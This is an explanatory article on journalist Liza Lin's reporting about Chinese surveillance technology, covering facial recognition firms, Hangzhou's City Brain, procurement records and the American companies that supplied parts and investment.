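# Liza Lin's reporting on Chinese surveillance technology firms and AI companies

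## Liza Lin's work and the surveillance firms she covers

Liza Lin is a technology reporter for The Wall Street Journal. Since 2017 she has written about the companies that supply Chinese police with cameras and facial recognition software, which turns a face into measurements and compares them with those of stored faces. She and her colleague Josh Chin wrote *Surveillance State* (2022), a book about how the Chinese Communist Party uses such technology to govern. Much of her own reporting covers who makes the equipment, who buys it, and who supplies the parts and funding.

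### From start-ups to surveillance

Lin comes from Singapore and spent nine years at Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Television before joining the Journal, according to Pan Macmillan's *Liza Lin*, a publisher's biography. By September 2022, she had covered the region for almost 15 years, eight of them from Shanghai, according to ChinaFile's *Liza Lin*. In Shanghai, she covered subjects for the Journal ranging from venture capital to artificial intelligence, and her work on venture capital led her to surveillance.

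Lin described how she began covering surveillance in an interview with Barboza (2022), *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its 'All-Seeing' Surveillance State*. In 2017 she was covering start-ups and noticed how much money was going into facial recognition. SenseTime, one of the companies raising a lot of it, invited her and Chin to its showroom, where staff told them that public security bureaus, the local police authorities, were buying the software. The visit led to the first article in a Journal series on state surveillance, which occupied the two reporters for the rest of the year.

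Later in 2017, an editor in Hong Kong passed on a friend's account of iris scanners at checkpoints in Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities were beginning to detain Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in large numbers. Chin drove there with a Journal videographer. Chin told Barboza that BuzzFeed's Megha Rajagopalan published the story first.

The series won the 2018 Gerald Loeb Award for International Reporting, a business journalism prize. Accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit. The podcast Gaslit Nation (2023) introduced Chin as the leader of the winning team, while Chin has said that he and Lin led the series together. The National Press Foundation describes Lin as one of several Journal winners, and Talking Biz News counts Eva Dou's work on surveillance technology as part of the same project. The award therefore recognized the team's work rather than Lin's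 articles alone. Lin was also on a team of Pulitzer finalists in 2021, for coverage of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

The division of labour is much clearer for the book, because the host of the Sinica podcast asked about it directly. In The China Project's transcript, *The age of state surveillance*, Chin says he covered Xinjiang, Uganda, New York, Shenzhen and most of the elite politics. Lin covered Chinese and American technology companies, corporate supply chains and the city of Hangzhou, and they shared some chapters, including the one on privacy. Lin said Chin had "the more sinister aspects of state surveillance", while she had the aspects that residents might find attractive. So the book's account of the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut, whom police called in for fingerprints, blood, a voice recording and a 3D face scan, rests on Chin's reporting. The account of Hangzhou, where the City Brain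 platform manages traffic with camera feeds and other data, rests on Lin's. She said they had both begun by assuming all state surveillance was nefarious, but changed their minds after meeting people who liked these systems.

Lin now works from Singapore. In an interview published in February 2026, she told Beketova that she had spent the past six years reporting on China from outside the country. Her subjects have changed with the industry. The Knight Science Journalism Program's *KSJ Announces 2026 Fellowship Class* (2025) lists them as the technology rivalry between the United States and China, supply chains and semiconductors.

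*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in June, is typical of this later work. It follows four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of training data to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. As in Lin's surveillance reporting, the central difficulty is that layers of intermediaries stand between an American manufacturer and the person or organisation that finally uses its product.

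Lin spent 2025–26 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as one of ten academic-year fellows of the Knight programme, which supports mid-career science journalists. Beketova reports that Lin was studying China's technological development there, including biotechnology and generative AI.

### How a camera network becomes a surveillance system

Lin explained to Barboza that in older closed-circuit systems, each camera could only record its footage to a server. Internet-protocol cameras, which send video over a data network, allowed the authorities to join whole systems together and run recognition software on the combined footage.

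*China's State Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces* (Chin and Lin, 2017), the first article of the series, describes how software then processes the faces. A program breaks a face down into measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, and combines them into a template. Early programs could compare only two photographs taken in fairly ideal conditions. Deep learning, in which software finds patterns in many examples by itself, made it possible to recognise a face that is turned to one side, smiling or older than in the stored picture.

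The software then compares the template with stored ones. Unlocking a phone requires checking one face against one stored template, while finding a suspect in a crowd requires checking every passing face against a whole list. China has an unusually good supply of stored faces because every citizen must hold a government photo ID by the age of 16 and the state keeps the images in a central database. Stored faces can also come from the cameras. One cyclist whom Chin and Lin met at a road crossing had jaywalked there before, and the system matched the two images of her and labelled her a repeat offender on a screen above the street.

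Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches on a large scale. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the police have a list of 1,000 suspects. Checking a million passers-by against that list would take a billion comparisons and produce about 1,000 false matches.

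In the last step, the system alerts the police. At the 2016 Group of 20 summit in Hangzhou, street cameras scanned pedestrians, software checked their faces against a list of criminal and terror suspects, and police received a message for each match. Chin experienced something similar in the Xinjiang desert, where armed police boxed in his car on a dirt road and told him that their cameras had picked him up and sent an alert. He did not say whether the cameras had recognised a face, a number plate or just a car in an odd place.

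In 2017 Chin and Lin could count only several dozen police agencies that were testing or using facial recognition, and they judged a national system to be years away. Five years later Lin still described the surveillance state to Barboza as all-seeing mainly "in a retrospective sense", meaning that the police can retrace a person's steps after that person has done something. Xinjiang had instant terrorism alerts and predictive policing, but she did not think the state had rolled them out evenly elsewhere.

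Chinese police use more than video to retrace someone's steps. They can ask companies such as Alibaba and Tencent for a suspect's purchases, contacts, messages and location. Lin pointed out that a senior police officer can approve the request in China, whereas American police would need a judge's approval. The state-owned telecom companies can also locate a phone by its SIM card.

In NüVoices' *A Conversation with Liza Lin on Digital Surveillance in China* (February 2023), Lin said that when she and Chin began the book she would have called only Xinjiang a true surveillance state, but that the term now fitted the whole country. The pandemic probably explains much of the change. In the Sinica interview, she and Chin had compared Covid-19 movement controls with methods first used in Xinjiang, and Lin noted that police elsewhere were using AI-enabled cameras to trace contacts of people who tested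 positive.

### The state programmes behind the sales

The demand for all this comes from government. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, and other agencies called for a nationwide video network that would be "omnipresent, completely connected, always on and fully controllable". They listed "facial comparison" among the techniques for improving it. The goal of a "completely connected" network mattered most to the industry because it gave police forces that had bought cameras district by district a reason to buy the networks, storage and software to connect them.

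Three programme names come up often in this business. Skynet, which began in the mid-2000s, is the police camera programme for cities. Sharp Eyes, which dates from the mid-2010s, extends the idea to townships and villages. Safe City is a looser label that companies use for police camera and data systems in China and abroad. Chin told Barboza that a 2020 survey by the political scientist Sheena Greitens had found Chinese-made Safe City systems in 80 countries.

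The start-ups told Chin and Lin that their best customers were local police bureaus, which the central authorities press to identify threats to social stability. In Analyse Asia's *Surveillance State with Liza Lin*, Lin said the state hopes to use the data to spot problems early, whether a public grievance or a planned attack, and deal with them before they grow.

### Camera makers and software firms

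Four companies recur in this reporting. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras and related equipment, while SenseTime and Megvii became known for software that recognises what is in the images, whichever company made the camera. The distinction has blurred, since Hikvision also supplies facial recognition and runs whole systems for the police, but it is still useful because a camera's brand doesn't show whether anyone is running facial recognition on its footage.

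Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is the largest of the four firms and has the clearest ties to the state. Setiwaldi (2023), in *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, traces its origin in 2001 to a research institute of China Electronics Technology Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group with roots in military research. A CETC subsidiary is still the controlling shareholder, and five state-owned corporations together hold over 40 percent of the shares, which trade in Shenzhen. Setiwaldi wrote for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group that wants sanctions on the company, but the ownership figures come from Hikvision's own publications. Hikvision sells products ranging from cameras and door-entry systems to "smart policing" platforms, and its customers include Chinese police forces and, abroad, schools, hospitals and government offices. Its revenue rose 28 percent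 in 2021 to 81.4 billion yuan.

Dahua, also from Hangzhou, is the second-largest maker of security equipment and sells similar products to similar customers. It had sales of $5.1 billion in 2021, about half of Hikvision's $10.1 billion in the same industry ranking. Together, Setiwaldi reports, the two accounted for over a third of the world market for security cameras. Fu Liquan, an entrepreneur, founded Dahua, which did not grow out of a state institute. He remained its controlling shareholder after it listed in Shenzhen, though the state-owned carrier China Mobile later bought a minority stake. Lin told the Sinica podcast that demand for cameras in China would eventually peak, and that Hikvision and Dahua would then have to find export markets to keep up their revenue and profit.

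SenseTime sells recognition software to social media companies as well as to the police. In 2017 it was also showing a system that, by its own account, could follow one person around a neighbourhood from camera to camera. Its co-founder Xu Li told Chin and Lin that two of its systems in Chongqing had identified 69 criminal suspects in their first 40 days. The letter from the local police that he produced credited SenseTime with 14 detentions, a much smaller number and the only one with a customer's name behind it. SenseTime grew on private investors' money and had no state parent like Hikvision's. It listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. (A photo caption in the Barboza interview has December 2022, but Lin, speaking in 2022, correctly puts the listing in the previous year.)

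Like SenseTime, Megvii began as a start-up with private backers, which in its case included Alibaba's group. It sells facial recognition to businesses and public bodies. It applied to list in Hong Kong in 2019 but did not complete the listing, so outsiders have had less information about its size. Megvii was one of the firms that worked with the Hangzhou police during the 2016 summit, when the system led to more than 60 detentions over a month, according to the companies' own tallies. The Hangzhou and Chongqing police did not answer the Journal's questions, so the evidence that the technology worked in those cities came largely from the companies selling it.

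### How many cameras

No official count appears in this reporting, and the figures vary widely. Chin and Lin used an estimate by the research company IHS Markit that China had 176 million public and private surveillance cameras in 2017 and would add about 450 million by 2020. In the 2022 Sinica interview, Lin spoke of "more than 400 million". That is well short of the 626 million that the 2017 estimate and forecast add up to, though old cameras also go out of service. The interview with Barboza from the same year quotes her as saying "about half a million". This must be a slip of the tongue or a transcript error, perhaps for half a billion, since Hikvision alone reported making over 55 million cameras in 2016.

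Even a reliable total would be easy to misread. The 2017 article compared China's 176 million cameras with about 50 million in the United States, but the United States had slightly more per person, with roughly one camera for every six or seven people, compared with one for every eight in China. The total also doesn't show how many cameras feed a facial recognition system. Chin and Lin wrote that nobody knew, and that any high-definition camera could potentially be linked to one.

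Camera counts for countries outside China have a different problem. A 2021 internet scan found 4.8 million Hikvision networks abroad, but each network can contain several cameras or dozens. Setiwaldi explains this, yet elsewhere the briefing describes the roughly 600,000 American networks as 600,000 cameras.

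## What Lin saw and was told: showrooms, sources and Hangzhou's City Brain

### The showroom and the police figures

Lin first saw police surveillance up close in a sales demonstration at SenseTime's Beijing office in 2017. Employees there were already scanning their faces to get through the door, she told Barboza, and a wall-sized screen showed the street outside. Software drew a box around every pedestrian, bicycle and car and added a label such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". In the lobby, she and Chin wrote in *China's State Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces*, a console estimated visitors' age, gender, mood and attractiveness and picked advertisements to match.

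A demonstration like this shows that software can label passers-by on a street the company has chosen, but not how often it picks the right person out of a crowd. For that, the reporters relied on the companies' own tallies from Chongqing and Hangzhou, which neither city's police confirmed. In Chongqing, SenseTime claimed to have identified 69 suspects in 40 days, while the police, in their letter, credited the company with 14 detentions.

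The gap between 69 and 14 may exist because police failed to catch some of the suspects, lost interest in them, or decided that the software had picked the wrong people. Only the last explanation would count against the software, and the figures don't show which explanations apply.

They also leave out false alarms. If, hypothetically, cameras checked one million faces a day and the software made one false match per 100,000 faces, there would be 10 false alarms a day, or 400 in 40 days. With 69 true matches over the same period, about six in seven alerts would point police to the wrong person. At one false match per million faces, there would be only 40 false alarms, and most alerts would be right. SenseTime's figure of 69 is compatible with either rate. A false alarm need not lead to a wrongful stop, since an officer can compare the two pictures first, but this adds work.

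The article is better supported where it describes the software in use. At the entrances to the Belt and Road Forum, an international meeting in Beijing in May 2017, paramilitary police stood beside consoles that instantly brought up the names, photos and profiles of two arriving guests. This was much easier than searching a street, because guests walk up to the camera and the software only has to check them against the people invited.

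At least five cities were using facial recognition on jaywalkers. In Fuzhou the authorities published offenders' names in local media and said they had notified some employers. Jiang Hui, who had recently ridden a scooter through a red light there, thought it reasonable to discourage jaywalking but couldn't see what an employer would do with the information.

### What police could ask of Alibaba and Tencent

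In November 2017 Lin and Chin turned from cameras to the records that Alibaba, Tencent and other internet companies hold. *China's Tech Giants Have a Second Job*, on the news-sharing site Slashdot, reproduces the opening of their article, which describes a police post on Alibaba's campus. People familiar with the operation said that employees used it to report suspected crimes, and that police used it to request data from the company's shopping and payment networks. A former employee said police had once asked him for the user ID and information of someone who had posted content related to terrorism, and he had handed it over.

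This is better evidence than a company's sales figures because the man was describing something he had done himself. But one case can't show how often police asked or whether Alibaba ever refused.

Lin's contrast with the United States, where police need a judge's approval for such requests, is real but slightly oversimplified. American police can get some basic account details with a subpoena, which doesn't always go through a judge, and Chin pointed out to The China Project that they can also buy data from brokers. Another difference Lin mentioned to Barboza seems more important. American data is held by many separate companies and agencies, while the Communist Party has almost unfettered access to all the data in China.

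Lin thinks China's Personal Information Protection Law hasn't changed this much. It restrains companies, such as estate agents who scan the faces of people entering a showroom, and it makes government agencies answerable for leaks. But it leaves national security agencies free to collect what they want without telling anyone.

### How City Brain manages traffic

In Hangzhou, Lin looked for what residents might like about the same technology. Alibaba and the city government designed City Brain in 2016 to deal with traffic jams. The platform takes in video from cameras at road junctions and the GPS positions of vehicles. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *City Brain*, also lists data from phone carriers, the mapping service AutoNavi and Wi-Fi probes, which detect nearby phones.

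Software uses this to work out how traffic is flowing and adjusts the signals, for instance by keeping lights green for longer on a busy road at rush hour. If the cameras pick up an accident, the system alerts the traffic police, who can clear the road. When Alibaba and the city launched a second version, after more than two years of testing, the head of the Hangzhou police said it covered 420 square kilometres and over 1,300 traffic lights. More than 200 officers were getting alerts on their phones, according to *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site.

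Ambulances can use the system too. When the driver switches on a link to City Brain, cameras recognise the number plate and the lights ahead turn green. Lin interviewed a man from the outskirts of Hangzhou whose mother had fallen into a river. A neighbour pulled her out (in another account, Lin said passers-by did), and an ambulance using the link took her to hospital. In CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, Lin said the green lights had halved the journey time.

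The son could confirm the accident and the rescue, but not that the system halved the ambulance's travel time, because that depends on how long the same ambulance would have taken without it. A proper test would compare many ambulance journeys on the same roads, with and without the green lights.

The figures for ordinary traffic have a similar weakness. Lin told CBS News that Hangzhou had dropped from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th within a couple of years. *Free Flowing*, in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, dates the two rankings to 2016 and 2018. CNN (2019) reported the same fall, but the claim that City Brain was responsible came from Alibaba. A ranking compares cities with each other, so Hangzhou could also have moved down the list because traffic elsewhere got worse. Better public transport could have helped as well. Lin remembered jams in which a car took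 40 minutes to cover about a mile, but also that the subway was "very immature" at the time.

Speeds are more informative than ranks. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives a 15.3 percent rise in average speed on roads where City Brain had controlled 128 junctions over the past year, which would shorten a journey by about 13 percent. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than the halving of travel time that a city police official mentions in the same article, perhaps for a particular route. Crediting City Brain with all of the gain would require knowing how speeds changed over the same year on similar roads it didn't control.

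Lin also overstated the problem City Brain had to solve. She told The China Project that Hangzhou's population had tripled in ten years, from 3.6 million to almost 11 million in 2020, while its road network stayed the same. The national census counted 8.7 million people in the municipality in 2010 and 11.9 million in 2020, a rise of 37 percent. Her lower figure may cover only the older urban districts, since the city has absorbed neighbouring areas.

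### The staged rescue

Lin was more sceptical of another Hangzhou story. State media had reported that a facial recognition system in a residential compound was helping to find lost children and elderly people with dementia. She spent a whole day there asking residents whether they knew a family it had helped. Then she went to the management office, where a promotional video playing on a loop showed the system finding a lost child. "Oh, that was me," the woman at the counter told her. "And we were acting." They had wanted to show residents what the system could do.

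She and Chin also found that a couple of other state media reports were half true or had no evidence behind them. Lin concluded that the system doesn't have to work the way the Party describes, as long as people believe it does. The book's name for this is "Potemkin AI".

Some people in their 2017 article already behaved as she describes. In Wenzhou, where the authorities had put cameras in and around churches, a pastor said officials had told him that the video went to police headquarters. He didn't know whether the cameras had facial recognition, but he assumed so, and he expected Party members and business owners to stop coming if they thought the same. A government critic said police had once boasted to him of a computer system that alerted them whenever he walked through certain intersections. The police may have been telling the truth, but they had a good reason to say this even if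 it was false.

Facial recognition can help find missing people, even though the video was acted, and Chin and Lin had reported one such case in 2017. Kidnappers took Fu Gui from his village in Chongqing when he was six and sold him to a family in Fujian. Years later he gave a photo of himself at ten to a charity that reunites stolen children with their parents, and his aunt sent it one of him at four. Baidu's facial recognition program matched the two, and Fu met his family again at 33. The match relied on photos that he and his aunt had provided willingly, and it used no street cameras.

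Officials still cite finding lost children as a reason to put facial recognition on the street. In November 2026, the Hong Kong police named this as one possible use of their camera network in a statement to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

### City Brain after Hangzhou, and Hong Kong's plan

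City Brain soon expanded beyond traffic. By April 2020 Hangzhou was using it in 11 areas, including health care, and in its response to COVID-19, according to *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020), an article on the city government's website. Its advocates now talk more about saving resources than about easing traffic jams. UN-Habitat (2026), the United Nations agency for cities, looks back on nearly a decade of the idea and argues that data and computing power can help cities save energy, water and building materials.

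Hong Kong is planning its own version. Its chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" on 16 September 2026, and the government expects to finish the first phase in early 2028 for about HK$200 million, according to the Information Services Department's *AI城市大腦首階段料2028年完成* (2026). Departments now watch separately for floods, landslides, fallen trees and blocked roads. The first phase will connect systems such as the AI landslide and flood monitors to the Security Bureau's emergency centre, so officials can see the data together.

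The government has studied similar systems in Shanghai and Hangzhou and expects the project to take six to nine years to become fully operational. If Hangzhou's platform took that long, it was either just reaching full operation or still a few years away when Lin described it in 2022.

As in Hangzhou, it is hard to separate running the city from watching its residents. Lee's description of the first phase, in the Hong Kong Information Services Department's *建設AI城市大腦提升治理* (2026), includes managing everyday public order as well as extreme weather. A senior official later said the system was not for surveilling individuals. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objects in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) that the plan also includes a police-led platform for major incidents, and that there are no clear limits on who can see the data or how long they can keep it.

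The Hong Kong police have gone further with a separate project, turning on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The software will track criminal suspects, monitor crowds and read number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The police told Zhao that officers would review whatever the system flagged and keep personal data for at most six months. They also said the network was partly meant to safeguard national security. If the government ever joined SmartView to the AI City Brain, the assurance about individuals would be hard to keep.

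### Seductive or terrifying

Lin told Barboza that state surveillance can be very "seductive" or very "terrifying", depending on who someone is and where they are. Her examples were Hangzhou, with its faster ambulances, and Xinjiang, where an algorithm's output could put someone in a camp. She told CBS News that the systems in the two places often came from the same manufacturers. Many of the people she met in Hangzhou felt the benefits outweighed the data collection. She didn't claim to have surveyed the city, and some people may have been careful about what they told a foreign reporter about the police.

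The "who" in her remark probably matters more than the "where". She said police in the wealthy eastern cities used facial recognition to look for fugitives and known drug dealers, and to monitor people who had just left prison. Most residents may well be glad of that, but a former prisoner who has served the sentence has less reason to be. The pastor in Wenzhou, who lived in the same prosperous province as the drivers of Hangzhou, thought the cameras would empty his church.

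Lin doesn't accept that Chinese people naturally care less about privacy. Nobody likes being watched, she told The China Project, but the idea of a right to privacy is newer in China and has spread mainly in the largest cities. People worried about their next pay packet think less about privacy. Censorship also affects which abuses the public hears about. State television has publicised leaks of customer data from companies, but state media kept quiet in 2022 when someone offered to sell a Shanghai police database containing the personal data of about a billion people. This makes it hard to treat public acceptance of surveillance as informed consent.

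Lin's account of how far the surveillance state had spread changed. In September 2022 she told Barboza that predictive policing was uneven, but by February 2023 she was describing a nationwide "perfect surveillance state" to NüVoices.

Both remarks can be true if the second is about how many people the state was watching. Health codes, the phone-based COVID passes that rated a person's risk from their recent movements, had extended tracking to almost every adult. In November 2022, people in several large cities protested against the zero-COVID policy, and police used the COVID tools to find the protesters, as Chin and Lin told Tiezzi in *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China's Domestic Surveillance*. Police were still tracing people after the event, the ability Lin had described in September, but they could now trace nearly anyone.

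"Perfect" is an overstatement, though. In their joint answers to Tiezzi in early 2023, she and Chin called China "one huge archipelago of data islands", because agencies guard their data from each other and their computer systems are often incompatible. ChinaFile's study of procurement notices also found that the systems were only partly connected. Chin and Lin made an exception for Hangzhou, where they thought officials had a nearly complete view.

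### COVID tracking and the end of zero-COVID

In September 2022 Lin called COVID "in a sense a victory for the Chinese surveillance state". As evidence, she cited death rates from the Johns Hopkins University database of one per 100,000 people in China and 315 in the United States. People she and Chin interviewed had said they would give up some privacy to avoid infection. But China had also closed its borders, tested whole cities and quarantined people, so the death rates can't show how much of the success was due to tracking.

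She also saw the limits of tracking, which she said works early in an outbreak, when officials can still find and isolate each contact. By the 2022 lockdowns the virus was spreading too fast for tracking, and the authorities had to shut people in. Some sent drones over apartment compounds to make sure nobody went out, or fitted doors with buzzers that alerted officials if a resident opened them too wide.

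The government dropped most of the controls in December 2022, shortly after the protests, and the virus spread across the country within weeks. In a 2023 paper in JAMA Network Open, Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate the number of excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. Their estimate was about 1.87 million, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The central estimate is equivalent to roughly 130 deaths per 100,000 people across the whole population, compared with the one per 100,000 that Lin had cited.

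That is still less than half her figure for the United States, so the controls may have saved a great many lives by holding the virus back until most people could get a vaccine. But much of the advantage she credited to surveillance in September 2022 was a delay that ended about three months later.

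## What contracts, company records and leaked files show

### From a tip to the contracts

Early in her reporting, Lin heard from researchers that much of China's surveillance equipment came from the West, particularly Silicon Valley. She told Beketova that at that point she had only their word for it. To check, she went through hundreds of Chinese government contracts that listed the brands and specifications the buyers wanted.

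The main public record of such purchases is the procurement notice, in which a government body describes what it wants to buy, or what it has bought and from whom. Lin told Barboza that buyers were very specific, asking for hard drives made by Seagate or Western Digital, or for a certain Intel or Nvidia chip. Officials have little reason to invent a parts list, so a notice is better evidence of what the police want than what a company tells visitors to its showroom.

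An order for a particular chip doesn't prove that the chip was used. The contractor may substitute another part, or the project may fail, and the chip's maker may never hear of the order. A police force may also have bought a particular brand of hard drive because it had very few others to choose from, since Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba control most of the world market for cheaper drives.

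### Two purchases followed through

In July 2021 the police department of Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, invited bids for a system to track foreign journalists, foreign students and other "suspicious people". According to the documents, which Reuters reported on that November, the police wanted to compile files on these people using 3,000 facial recognition cameras linked to national and regional databases. The police awarded the contract, worth 5 million yuan (about $782,000), that September to the Chinese software company Neusoft, which had two months to finish the work. Haver's report for the security research company Recorded Future, *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, cites the case as an example of police intelligence work.

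These records show what the police wanted, whom they hired and what they agreed to pay. The price works out to less than 1,700 yuan for each of the 3,000 cameras, even with nothing set aside for software, so Neusoft was probably connecting cameras the province already had. Reuters couldn't establish whether the system was running.

*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), written for the American research organisation C4ADS, describes a smaller purchase whose parts are easier to see. In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang, signed a 796,900-yuan (about $113,000) contract for a "smart campus" system. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies in the region and is under American sanctions.

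The school ordered 15 facial recognition terminals from Hikvision, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each had to store up to 50,000 faces and identify a person in under 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks a curfew, the system sends staff an alert with a photo and the student's details. Ten ASUS desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards run the facial recognition. The school would accept a graphics card from either Nvidia or its American competitor AMD for the software that reports on students entering and leaving the dormitory.

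That last choice shows a limit of the method, because the specification alone doesn't establish which card the contractor installed. The 0.2 seconds is also a requirement rather than a test result, and it doesn't measure how often the terminals confuse two students. Nothing in the order suggests that Intel or Nvidia knew about the school. Their chips came inside computers from ASUS, a Taiwanese company, and would normally have passed through a distributor. The chips were ordinary gaming PC parts, which American companies could sell to China without an export licence.

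Kondi found the case by searching about 420,000 approved projects in Xinjiang for mentions of data centres, and warns readers not to generalise from it. The buyer was a school rather than a police force, though critics describe vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation.

### The American suppliers

In November 2019 the Journal published Lin and Chin's findings about American suppliers. The Hill's *US tech companies behind much of China's massive surveillance industry* summarises the article and adds statements from two of the companies.

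Seagate and Western Digital had sold hard drives to Hikvision, which the United States had put on its Entity List a month earlier. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive specified American exports. Both suppliers said they obeyed all laws and were monitoring the situation in Xinjiang. Western Digital added that it did not sell to the Chinese government, though its customer Hikvision does.

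Intel gave money, chips and technical help to NetPosa, a Chinese company that worked for the Ministry of Public Security and for police in dozens of cities, reportedly including some in Xinjiang. Intel said its processors are general-purpose products resold by distributors, and that it can't always know or control what customers do with them. This explanation is convincing for processors resold several times before they reach the police, but less so for NetPosa, because Intel's investment arm invested in the company in 2010, according to China Digital Times. An investor would normally find out who a company's main customers are.

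Hewlett Packard Enterprise owned 49 percent of New H3C, whose equipment Chinese police used. H3C's customers included Aksu, a Xinjiang city where satellite images appeared to show several internment camps. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it did not control H3C, had not known about the sales and was looking into them. It also said H3C had confirmed that "multi-purpose enterprise IT equipment" had gone to authorities in Xinjiang.

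In an interview with The China Project, Lin called the argument that suppliers can't know who ultimately uses their products "a bit of a cop-out." The host, Kaiser Kuo, objected that a hard drive is a commodity that could store police video or something harmless. Lin agreed that resale made enforcement difficult, but thought companies could still look harder at their supply chains.

Lin's case is strongest where a company has designed products for the surveillance market. She told CBS News that Seagate and Western Digital had optimised some of their drives for surveillance, which means recording video from many cameras around the clock. Haver notes that Seagate also reportedly developed the first such drive with Hikvision and sent engineers to China to work on later ones. If so, Seagate knew who its customer was, even if it didn't know which police forces would use the drives.

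### Suppliers and investors

In 2018, Lin and Chin examined a list of 37 companies that the China Security and Protection Industry Association had recognised for "breakthrough work" on Safe Cities. Lin told Barboza that about half had some connection to American companies.

She called these supply-chain relationships, but her examples included investors. Qualcomm makes chips but also invests in other companies, Silver Lake is an investment firm, and SoftBank is a Japanese investor, so the figure of half doesn't show how many of the 37 depended on American parts. Award winners are also unlikely to be typical, because large, successful firms are more likely than small installers to attract foreign investors and to disclose them.

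Selling parts and buying shares create different kinds of responsibility. A parts maker can say that its product has many other uses and passes through distributors. An investor has chosen a particular company and usually gets to see its accounts and plans. But a fund with a small stake has little say over which customers the company accepts, while the only maker of a suitable chip could stop selling it.

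SenseTime's early backers included Fidelity, Silver Lake, Qualcomm and the venture capital firm IDG, all of which Lin described to The China Project as American. They put money in before the company listed in Hong Kong. American private equity and venture capital firms, she told CBS News, were the first to give Chinese surveillance start-ups a leg up. (CBS credits the remark to Chin in its summary and to Lin in the transcript. It fits the work she did on corporate supply chains.)

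American investment funds, retirement systems and universities were still investing in SenseTime and its main rival, Megvii, in 2019, according to Commonweal's review of *Surveillance State*, although both companies supplied technology to the Xinjiang police. Pension funds and universities often invest through outside managers, so some may not have known what they owned, though the managers had less excuse for not knowing.

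The connections could also run through several companies. SenseTime held 49 percent of SenseNets, whose parent company was NetPosa, according to China Digital Times. American money had gone into both SenseTime and NetPosa without any American company having to deal with SenseNets itself.

### Thousands of notices

A few hundred contracts are enough to show that Chinese police wanted American hard drives. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed a much larger set, some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents, to find out what officials were building across the country. The documents covered purchases by central and local governments from 2004 to May 2020. They concluded that coordination between the systems was "partial at best" and that it was uncertain how well the systems worked. But they also found that Chinese surveillance differed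 dramatically from other countries' in its scale and in how officials carried it out.

The documents also record officials' reasons for buying. Since 2006, officials in Xiqiao, a southern Chinese town of about 300,000 people, had put up over 1,700 cameras, more than 300 of them for facial recognition. They wanted to solve "the difficult problem of how to control people", according to a document quoted in Fortune (2020).

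Officials in Xiqiao had about one camera for every 175 residents. At that rate, officials across China would have about eight million cameras, far fewer than the 400 million that Lin described to CBS News as largely state-owned. Xiqiao may have had unusually few, or its documents may have left out cameras belonging to other public bodies. But the gap is so large that private cameras probably make up much more of the national total than Lin suggested.

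Haver used similar records to see whether American parts were still reaching Xinjiang after the 2019 article. Police bodies there appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital drives in roughly the first half of 2022, including some designed for surveillance. That is a modest number, enough to store a month of high-definition video from roughly 3,000 cameras if each drive held eight terabytes. But the purchases show that the trade had survived three years of bad publicity. Haver thinks export controls very likely did not cover many of the products in the report.

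Police bodies sometimes have to file assessments justifying the purchase of a foreign product. In some cases they consider it better than the Chinese alternatives, and in others they need equipment that works with what a partner organisation already has. One favourite is Cognitech, a Californian company whose software sharpens blurred video. A Chinese distributor claims over 80 police customers for it. That is the seller's own figure, but Haver found references to Cognitech products in police purchasing records from 2010 to 2021. The software is much more specialised than a hard drive, so calling it "general-purpose" would be a weak defence, though police everywhere also need to sharpen video in ordinary criminal cases.

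### What the leaked files add

The Associated Press went much further than Lin in September 2025. Kang (2025) wrote in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" that state. The investigation drew on thousands of procurement records (many from ChinaFile), tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential government and corporate documents, and interviews with more than 100 people.

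The best evidence for the word "designed" concerns the Golden Shield, a programme to digitise the Chinese police that began around 2000. Classified blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked on the programme's second phase with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor. The plan included databases for tracking hundreds of thousands of people online, and one stated aim was to "consolidate Communist Party rule". Leaked emails and marketing posts also show Chinese agents selling IBM's i2 software to police, including in Xinjiang. The software finds connections between people.

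IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it was not responsible if someone was abusing an old system today. It said it had no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had stopped working with Huadi in 2019.

Leaked plans and emails can fill a gap in procurement notices by showing what a seller and buyer discussed before the order. Marketing can also fill gaps. Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019. In 2022, Seagate promoted drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that helped police "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on police watch lists. A company that writes such advertisements can't plausibly say it had no idea who might buy the product, but the advertisements don't show what any particular buyer did with it.

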